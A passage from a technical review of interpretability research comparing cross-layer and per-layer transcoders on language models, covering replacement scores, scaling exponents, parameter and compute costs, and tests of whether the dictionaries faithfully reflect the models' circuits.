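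Larger CLTs also have more specific latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fires on all of them. The latents became less general as the CLT grew. They group such latents by hand when they read a graph, so a larger CLT has lower error but requires more manual grouping.

### Where the gap in replacement scores comes from

Ameisen and colleagues list these figures for CLTs and PLTs with 10 million latents each:

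| Measure | CLT | PLTs | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |

Each of these figures comes from the graph of a single prompt, so they are not averages. Ameisen and colleagues link these graphs as illustrations. They pruned the linked graphs, and removing a node adds its influence to the errors, so the scores may differ from those of the full graphs. They also plot averages for unpruned graphs from a set of 260 prompts. They report that, in this plot, moving from PLTs to a CLT brings the largest improvement, and adding latents brings large but diminishing returns.

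Still, the single-prompt figures suggest why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are nearly equal. Applying the c^m approximation gives

```
CLT:   0.80^2.3 = 0.60   (reported: 0.61)
PLTs:  0.78^3.7 = 0.40   (reported: 0.37)
```

The calculation combines path lengths from one prompt with scores from another, so the close agreement may be partly luck. If the calculation is roughly right, the CLT scores higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps, with each step only slightly more accurate. PLTs with a completeness of 0.78 and paths as short as the CLT's would score about 0.56, close to the CLT's 0.61.

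Shorter paths also reduce the risk that one missing latent breaks a chain. But they are more accurate only if the original model also uses the shorter path, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy example in which it does not.

### Does the gap change with size?

Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs beat PLTs on all their dictionary metrics, including reconstruction error at a given L0 and two automated measures of interpretability. They don't report whether the lead changes with dictionary size.

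The replacement score would be a poor guide to this even with exact values for every size. Suppose path lengths stay at 2.3 and 3.7, and both designs have the same share c of non-error input at each step. As the dictionaries grow, c rises and the scores change as follows:

| Non-error share c | CLT replacement score | PLT replacement score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
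| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The gap between the two designs widens and then closes, even though each step is equally accurate in both at every size. Top-token agreement has a similar problem, because it can't exceed 100% and errors compound on the way to the output. Only a plot of reconstruction error against dictionary size at equal L0 could show whether the scaling exponents differ.

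There is some reason to expect a constant offset. In many transformers, including the 18-layer model, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a direction written early becomes a smaller part of the stream unless later layers write it again. A CLT can rewrite the direction with one latent that writes to all of those layers, while PLTs need a separate latent at each one, as in the chain of seven Copenhagen latents that Ameisen and colleagues found.

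If the average feature needs r latents in PLTs and one in a CLT, PLTs act like a CLT with 1/r as many latents. For r = 5 and an exponent of 0.16, the PLTs' error would be 29% higher than the CLT's at every size, so the two lines would be parallel on a log-log plot.

They would not be parallel if r depended on how common a feature is. A larger dictionary mostly adds rarer features. If the model repeats these at fewer layers than common features, the average r falls as the dictionary grows and the gap narrows, whereas repeating them at more layers widens it. This is an inference from the capacity-allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, and no published experiment measures how r changes with feature frequency.

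### What a cross-layer latent costs

The comparison at 10 million latents gives the CLT far more parameters. A PLT latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, while a CLT latent has an extra decoder vector for each later layer. If a CLT covers L layers with the same number of latents in each, the average latent has (L+1)/2 decoder vectors, and its parameter count relative to a PLT latent is

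```
(1 + (L+1)/2) / 2 = (L+3) / 4
```

| Language model | MLP layers covered | Decoder vectors per CLT latent | Parameters relative to a PLT latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 6.5 | 3.75 times |
| 18-layer research model | 17 | 9 | 5 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13.5 | 7.25 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 18.5 | 9.75 times |

The number of parameters per cross-layer latent varies widely around the average. In the 18-layer model, which has no MLP in its first layer, it ranges from nine times that of a PLT latent in the first covered layer to the same as a PLT latent in the last.

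The CLT with 10 million latents has as many parameters as PLTs with 50 million latents in total. If PLT error falls as a power law in the number of latents with an exponent of 0.16, using five times as many latents lowers it by 23%. A CLT whose error is less than 23% below that of the PLTs at equal width would therefore have higher error than PLTs with the same number of parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the designs at equal training compute. CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. The researchers attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each latent requires. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more efficiently.

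Equal training compute is an easier test for CLTs than equal parameters. Ameisen and colleagues lengthen training almost in proportion to the number of latents, so doubling a dictionary nearly quadruples its training compute. If they trained PLTs by the same rule, the same compute would train only about 2.3 times as many PLT latents as CLT latents on the 18-layer model, compared with five times as many at equal parameters. At an exponent of 0.16, 2.3 times as many latents lower the error by 12%. If CLTs and PLTs tied at equal compute, CLTs would therefore have moderately lower error at equal width, and perhaps higher error at equal parameters.

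Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes substantial compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. For a CLT with 5 million latents on Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,840 hours.

The computation per latent also depends on the software. A straightforward implementation multiplies every latent by its decoder vectors, including the inactive latents. Zhuo and colleagues do this only for the active ones. By their operation counts, this reduces the arithmetic of one training step on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base about 56-fold. Nearly all the remaining arithmetic is in the encoder, which is no larger than in PLTs with the same number of latents. The measured speedup was only 2.9 times (from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds per step on 128 processors),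 presumably because moving data takes much of the time. The decoder parameters still have to fit in memory, so a CLT latent still takes almost ten times as much memory as a PLT latent.

Cross-layer transcoders can be better than per-layer transcoders per latent, but the ranking can differ at equal memory or equal compute. Sparse decoding changes the ranking by compute without changing the dictionaries.

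### Comparisons at equal parameters

The best open comparison comes from *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. For it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of width 131,072 and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of width 32,768 on GPT-2 small. The CLTs have 3.75 times as many parameters per latent, but the PLTs are four times as wide, so they have slightly more parameters in total.

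Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on 260 prompts, especially with at most a few hundred active latents per token. Lindsey and colleagues describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse" and report that CLTs also outperform them on Llama 3.2 1B.

This is stronger evidence for CLTs than a comparison at equal width, but short training may have favoured them. Every dictionary on GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens. In the BatchTopK runs of Koriagin and colleagues, short training hurt wide dictionaries most. Those runs used autoencoders on a different language model, but the PLTs here, with four times the width, probably would also have gained more from longer training. The comparison also covers only one size for each design, so it can't measure a difference in slope.

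Lindsey and colleagues tried two ways to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute. One adds the linear shortcut of a skip transcoder to every PLT. A latent's output can then pass through the shortcuts of later layers, which gives the latent something like the extra decoders of a CLT. On GPT-2, these skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than plain PLTs at equal L0, but their replacement scores were no better. On Llama 3.2 1B, they outperformed plain PLTs overall, but by less than CLTs did.

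The shortcut carries everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. Squared error counts all of the shortcut's output toward the dictionary's reconstruction, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier latents. Lindsey and colleagues think this is why the two measures give conflicting results. A skip PLT could therefore have a better scaling curve for reconstruction without being any better for circuit tracing.

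Their other attempt was an incremental CLT, in which latents share the decoder vectors that write to a given layer. It needs no more arithmetic than PLTs with the same number of latents. At roughly equal parameters it performed about as well as PLTs, and adding a shortcut brought its performance close to that of a full CLT. The authors were still investigating that result.

A further experiment separates the replacement score from the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a skip PLT on GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions with all MLPs replaced:

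| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Normalized error | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The predictions improved considerably while the graphs got slightly worse. The researchers suggest a different weighting of the two training goals might have avoided this. Even so, a lower KL divergence at larger sizes would not be enough to show that the graphs explain more.

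Other open work provides little evidence on how the two designs scale relative to each other. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trains both on ViT-B/32, an image model, with the same TopK sparsity. CLTs matched PLTs or did slightly better when the dictionaries replaced MLPs only for the token that summarises the image. When the dictionaries replaced MLPs for all tokens, the two designs behaved alike, and both did badly if the replacement covered every layer. Cross-layer decoders may therefore improve accuracy only slightly in some models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs and building attribution graphs, makes larger experiments easier but refers readers to earlier work for a comparison with standard transcoders.

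### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues report the only fitted width exponent for whole-model transcoders. They trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base with their own method for choosing active latents, Cross-Layer TopK. For each token, it ranks the latents of all 36 layers together by activation multiplied by the combined length of the latent's decoder vectors. It keeps the top 360, an average of ten per layer, though the number in each layer can vary.

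They compared it with three other selection methods at 32,768 latents per layer. All four dictionaries are CLTs, including the one they call "Per-Layer TopK", which keeps ten latents in every layer but lets them write to later layers. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| CLT | L0 | Normalized error | Dead latents | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
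| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK at inference | 289 | 29.04% | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK gives 12 to 14 latents to most of layers 10 to 22, where Per-Layer TopK performs worst, and fewer than one to the last layer. Compared with Per-Layer TopK, it has lower error in the first 27 layers and higher error in the last nine. The average error falls by only about 2% in relative terms, while the replacement score rises from 0.577 to 0.617. The c^m approximation predicts part of this larger rise, because a small gain in completeness compounds over several steps.

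The JumpReLU dictionary has the highest error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active latents, which provide more paths through the graph. Taking absolute values may also raise its score, since contributions that cancel each other still count, and more latents produce more of them. When dictionaries differ in L0, ranking them by replacement score can reverse their ranking by error.

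### How much of JumpReLU's deficit is the activation function?

JumpReLU's error is 19% higher than Cross-Layer TopK's, and the gap would be wider if JumpReLU's L0 were not larger. The sparsity exponent that Zhuo and colleagues fitted (0.13) implies that a JumpReLU dictionary with an L0 of 360 would have an error about 22% higher than Cross-Layer TopK's.

Dead latents account for some of this gap. JumpReLU has about 19,300 live latents per layer, while Cross-Layer TopK has about 31,700. With a width exponent of 0.16, that difference raises JumpReLU's error by about 8%, which is a little over a third of the gap on a log scale. The remaining gap is about 13%, assuming that the TopK exponents apply to JumpReLU and that dead latents don't increase the error in other ways.

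The rest may come from the training method. Zhuo and colleagues penalised the squared distance between L0 and a target of 360, following a recipe from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope. The penalty weakens near the target, so L0 stalled at 452. Many latents also died if L0 fell too quickly during training, which made the result sensitive to the penalty weight.

Other teams got better results from JumpReLU with a different penalty. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty modestly outperformed the alternatives they tried for CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues also used a tanh penalty, and JumpReLU was the best activation function for their GPT-2 CLTs. On Llama 3.2 1B, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK performed about equally. The large deficit on Qwen is therefore evidence that one JumpReLU recipe failed on a large CLT, but only weak evidence against JumpReLU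 in general. It provides no evidence about scaling exponents, because Zhuo and colleagues compared the two activation functions at a single width.

### Is the CLT exponent the same as for autoencoders?

Zhuo and colleagues trained Cross-Layer TopK dictionaries with 2^13 to 2^15 latents per layer at k = 10, and then varied k from 5 to 20 at 2^15 latents per layer. Here m is the width per layer and k is the average number of active latents per layer:

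```
error ∝ m^(−0.16)
error ∝ k^(−0.13)
```

Doubling the width lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents lowers it by about 9%. Zhuo and colleagues describe both exponents as "of the same order" as those implied by Gao and colleagues' joint scaling law for TopK autoencoders.

Checking this requires choosing which k in the autoencoder law corresponds to a CLT. If each layer has 10 active latents, the first MLP output draws on 10 and the last on all 360, with an average of 185. For each choice of k, the table gives the slopes of total error in the joint law, with the width slope taken at 2^14 latents and the sparsity slope at 2^15.

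| k in the autoencoder law | Slope with width | Slope with k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 185 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 360 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Cross-Layer TopK, as measured | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The sparsity exponent agrees well regardless of k. The width exponent agrees if a CLT behaves like an autoencoder with a few hundred active latents, but it is more than twice as large if a CLT behaves like one with ten. "Of the same order" fits both cases, so it is too loose to show whether the designs share an exponent. ReLU and TopK autoencoders differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 at equal L0.

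The widths also span only a factor of four, so a 1% error at one end changes the exponent by 0.007, and a combined error of 3% would be enough to move it from 0.16 to 0.14 or 0.18. The fit has no irreducible term, and this range is too narrow to estimate one reliably. Zhuo and colleagues trained all the dictionaries on 3.2 billion tokens because the loss had levelled off by then, which reduces the risk of undertraining, but they used the same learning rate for every width without tuning it for each.

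The targets also differ, since the autoencoder law describes activations of GPT-4 and the CLT exponent describes the average error over 36 MLP outputs of another model. Errors in individual layers range from a few percent to over 40%, so the exponent mostly reflects the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. If the two numbers match, it could be because differences in the data and the design happen to cancel.

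Zhuo and colleagues did not fit curves for PLTs, autoencoders or JumpReLU CLTs on the same activations, and the cost of training kept them from testing larger sizes. The most useful addition would be a PLT sweep on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same tokens, widths and total of 360 active latents. This would only require removing the decoders that write to later layers, which would leave about a tenth of the parameters in each run.

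## Tests against known mechanisms and interventions

To test mechanistic faithfulness, researchers either make the same change in the original model and the replacement model and compare the effects, or train dictionaries on a network whose mechanisms they already know. Ameisen and colleagues ran the first kind of test on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of several sizes. The larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but were no more faithful than the smaller ones, and were slightly less faithful in some respects.

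### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues test the error-corrected replacement model for a single prompt, which matches the original model exactly until something changes. They freeze the attention patterns in both models and perturb both at one token by adding a latent's encoder direction to the residual stream, adding a random direction, or changing an earlier latent. They consider changing an earlier latent the most realistic perturbation, because random directions may matter little to the model and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions.

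At each later layer, they subtract the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones. This gives the change u in the original model and the change v in the replacement. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of u, the two measures are related by

```
normalized error = 1 + r² − 2rc
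```

where c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of v divided by the length of u. With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. The reported averages therefore fit a replacement that responds by the right amount in a somewhat wrong direction, although a response only 0.6 times as long would give the same error.

The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size can become very inaccurate. For example, if c fell to 0.6 and the replacement's response became three times too long, the error would be 6.4, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors are the cause. In the original model, a larger residual stream raises the normalization factor, which scales down what the next block reads. The replacement keeps the old factor, so it lacks this limit on growth.

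On the 18-layer model, agreement in direction is similar for CLTs of all sizes, though slightly lower for the largest. Errors in magnitude are worse for larger dictionaries. This may be because a larger dictionary has more latents close to their thresholds, so a perturbation wrongly activates more of them, but nobody has tested this.

PLTs have higher reconstruction error than CLTs at the same width, but they do about as well on this test. Their changes point in roughly the right direction as often as those of CLTs, and their normalized error is lower one layer after the perturbation. After several layers, errors in the largest PLTs grow slightly faster, perhaps because signals pass through more latents. This comparison uses perturbations scaled to change layer 6 by a fixed proportion, because the error depends on the size of the perturbation.

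Ameisen and colleagues also removed each latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graphs. Part of this agreement is automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear and almost certain to appear. Only the indirect effects are a real test. The case studies are also lenient tests, because they usually perturb groups of latents and use whichever layer gives the largest effect.

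None of these tests covers attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, its graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that fires after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model chose 1945.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one step

The toy example mentioned earlier, in which a CLT finds a shorter path than the original model uses, is a network with two MLP layers and hand-set weights. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d):

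```
layer 0:  e = ReLU(a − b − 1)    f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
          g = ReLU(c − d − 1)    h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
layer 1:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1; if a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The same holds for c, d, g and h. The sum e + f + g + h therefore reaches 2, and i equals 1, only when both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the layer-1 neuron has to use the results of layer 0.

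The network's creators trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLTs' layer-1 latents read only e, f, g and h and fired only when the expression was true, as the original neuron does. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used eight latents in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote i directly through their second decoder. The other four detected equal pairs.

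It is easy to check that such a lookup table can work. The sum of four terms, one for each choice of signs,

```
i = Σ ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)
```

is correct for all 16 inputs and never uses e, f, g or h. But it gives the wrong account of the network. Cutting the connection between the two layers of the original destroys the answer, while the CLT's graph shows no such connection.

### Why extra decoders cost almost nothing

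The CLT needs active latents in layer 0 anyway to reconstruct e, f, g and h. Once a latent is active, a second decoder adds little to the sparsity penalty. In a standard TopK dictionary, a second decoder doesn't affect sparsity at all, because TopK limits only the number of active latents.

JumpReLU CLTs trained by the method of Ameisen and colleagues do pay for longer decoders. For each latent the penalty is

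```
λ tanh(c × activation × combined decoder length)
```

where c is now a constant set before training. The combined length is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, its combined length is √N, not N. With c and the activation both equal to 1, one latent that writes to two layers costs 0.89λ, while two latents that write to one layer each cost 1.52λ. The tanh also levels off, so for a strongly active latent even a large increase in decoder length is nearly free.

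One change proposed alongside the toy model is to add up the separate decoder lengths, so that N decoders would count N times as much as one inside the tanh, rather than √N times. A commenter who had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed over layers. This informal report suggests that the √N scaling isn't the main cause. Even with the change, the tanh would keep the penalty for additional decoders small for strong latents. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce training compute.

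A wider dictionary could make the problem worse. A lookup table usually needs more units than a circuit that reuses intermediate results, so a small dictionary may not have room for one. A larger dictionary can fit more of these shortcuts, and each can lower the reconstruction error while making the graph less faithful. This would be consistent with the mild decline in the largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, but so would other explanations. Training CLTs of several widths on a network with a known multi-step mechanism would test it directly.

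### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence for shortcuts there is indirect. The toy model paper includes JumpReLU CLTs and PLTs trained on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer, 100 million tokens, and a target of 12 to 15 active latents per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, even though their layers were also trained together on one combined loss.

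We would expect this pattern if early latents take over work from later layers. We would also expect it if the CLT works as intended, since representing a repeated feature only once, at an early layer, leaves fewer latents active later. The two cases can't be distinguished by the count alone. The pattern also isn't universal, since the Cross-Layer TopK dictionary of Zhuo and colleagues gave the most latents to the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base.

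On Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers compared attribution graphs from an open CLT with graphs from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. They added up the positive direct contributions to the most likely output token, layer by layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the transcoders, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT. The two sets of dictionaries came from separate projects, so cross-layer decoders may not be the only cause of the difference.

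They then looked at one prediction in detail. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer graph has two important groups of late latents. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The second group also works outside the licence:

- It fired in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts.
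- Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling".
- In an invented licence, suppressing it also shifted the prediction towards "-ing" forms.

The researchers could not find a counterpart in the CLT, whose graph connects the output mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with a little memorisation, while the CLT graph suggests that it just reproduces the licence from memory.

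A commenter objected that this may just be one missed latent. The objection is reasonable, because any finite dictionary leaves some out, and one example is little evidence of how often that happens. The researchers answered that the training loss makes such omissions systematic, and that they were working on more cases. They also accept that the model might have memorised the phrase, in which case the intermediate steps in the PLTs would be spurious. The steering results make this less likely, but they mainly show that the verb latents write in directions that affect the output, not that the model needs those directions to predict "sell".

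### When merging layers is justified

Ameisen and colleagues make a good case for merging layers that strengthen the same feature without transforming it, since these layers act much like one wide MLP. Merging becomes a problem when a later layer turns an intermediate result into something else.

The directions of features can help show whether layers perform a two-step computation or merely add to the same feature. In the toy network, e, f, g and h lie at right angles to i, so layer 0 can't simply be writing an early version of i. The stronger test is to block what one layer passes to the next. Most of the behaviour should survive if the layers merely add to the same feature, but a two-step computation should break.

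Real examples can be less clear. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues see Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the two places then reinforce each other over several layers. This exchange does not appear in the CLT graph. If the original model works this way, the CLT has merged two interacting features by treating their interaction as simple repetition.

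Another commenter suggested judging faithfulness by behaviour on new inputs. The toy network shows how this could work. Let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, which is outside the training set:

```
original:      e = 2, f = g = h = 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
lookup table:  every term is ReLU(3 − 3) or ReLU(−3 − 3), so i = 0
```

The lookup table is the four-term formula above, which may differ in its details from what the CLT learned. PLTs that copied the original neurons would give the right answer.

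The toy model's creators liked the test but didn't accept it as a definition. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same answer for every input but work differently. The commenter replied that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions. That seems the more useful standard for researchers who want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and they can measure it at every dictionary size.

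Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with zero error on its training data could compute a different function from the model on other inputs. They also report a failure on an unusual input. When they sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from.

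### A language model with known units

*Sparse Transformer* works around the lack of ground truth by training a language model whose MLP units are already sparse. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token. In an automated test, these neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss (0.866 against 0.605, where guessing scores 0.5).

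The MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. An ideal dictionary would recover all 8,192. The paper trains an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the third MLP, each with 8,192 latents. For each true vector, it finds the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity and averages these similarities. Random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24.

| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
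|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder matches the true vectors more closely than the SAE in all five settings, and the results barely vary across three random seeds. Lower error does not fully explain this. The transcoder with k = 4 and the SAE with k = 16 have almost the same error, but their similarities to the true vectors are 0.661 and 0.469. The Matryoshka transcoder and the SAE with k = 8 also have about the same error, but their similarities are 0.559 and 0.464. Evidently, an SAE can find other sets of directions that reconstruct the output about as well, and using the MLP's input helps a transcoder avoid these.

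This is the best available evidence that transcoders are more mechanistically faithful than SAEs with the same number of latents, but it is limited to SAEs on MLP outputs. The test also suits transcoders, because the MLP has nearly the same form as a TopK transcoder. Transcoders still rank above SAEs when a change to k or the selection rule removes the exact match, but every version still approximates sparse ReLU units. It is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for the dense MLPs of ordinary language models.

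Even here, the transcoder can reconstruct the layer accurately without finding the right units. With k = 8 it explains 99% of the variance, but its average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so the common ones may well have higher similarity. In a separate experiment, *Sparse Transformer* trains an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same layer. The MLP reaches an error of 0.078, although each of its neurons mixes about 150 of the original ones.

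All the dictionaries have as many latents as the MLP has neurons, so the experiment doesn't test whether a wider SAE would catch up.

### Latents that copy single neurons

For ordinary language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski use the original neurons as a reference. They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test). In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features make up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all activations.

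To test faithfulness, they compare Jacobians. For a transcoder, the Jacobian on a given token is the sum over its active latents

```
J = Σ d_f e_fᵀ
```

where e_f is the direction that latent f detects and d_f is the direction it writes. They compute the cosine similarity between this matrix and the Jacobian of the MLP, treating each as one long vector. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B the results are:

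| Latents included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active latents | about 0.3 |
| Only latents that copy a neuron | about 0.3 |
| Only the other latents | about 0.05 |

The pattern holds in the late layers of all six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders tested, on models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In those layers, keeping only the original MLP's most active neurons, with as many neurons as the transcoder has active latents, scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. The neurons have a built-in advantage, since their Jacobian is part of the one it has to match. Still, the result shows that a transcoder could be considerably more faithful with the same number of active units.

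A similarity of 0.3 need not contradict the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found one layer after a perturbation, because the two measures differ. If the 0.8 describes the residual stream, part of it is automatic, since the stream carries the perturbation forward whatever the MLPs do. For example, if the MLP's response in both models is at right angles to the perturbation and 0.63 times as long, a similarity of 0.3 between the responses gives a similarity of 0.8 between the total changes.

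A similar result appears in a circuit that other researchers had already traced to neurons. Llama 3.1 8B does addition partly with 28 neurons in layer 18. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, most of the latents that write to the relevant directions are copies of these neurons. Only these copies have a strong effect, and removing their contributions lowers addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

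The remaining latents may still be meaningful. Many detect particular word pairs such as "social security", which single neurons in dense models almost never do. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder latent and the best neuron for detecting each of 1,500 word pairs in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most activated the latent contained the pair 75.6% of the time, compared with about 0% for the neuron. A latent like this may represent something real about the text without corresponding to a step in the MLP's computation. The Jacobian also measures only the effects of tiny changes, so these latents might matter more under larger interventions.

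The width sweep gives little reason to expect larger dictionaries to align better. In TopK transcoders with k = 64, neuron copies make up 25% of activations at 32,000 latents, 16% at 128,000, 20% at 256,000 and 13% at a million. The number of active copies per token falls from about 16 at the smallest width to 8 at the largest. If these copies account for most of the alignment at every width, alignment may well fall too, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report the Jacobian comparison by width.

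Training seems to matter more than size. In the TopK transcoders, many latents that don't copy neurons stayed close to their random starting directions (median similarity 0.48). In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, most working latents moved far from theirs. Starting each encoder from the direction of a neuron instead raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents. Two transcoders of equal width can therefore have the same error but very different latents, which a plot of error against width would not show.

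Shabalin and Piotrowski also did a preliminary analysis of open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent relied on its decoders to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They took this as a sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But a latent that correctly combines the computations of neurons in several layers need not resemble any one of them, so either shortcuts or correct merging could produce this correlation.
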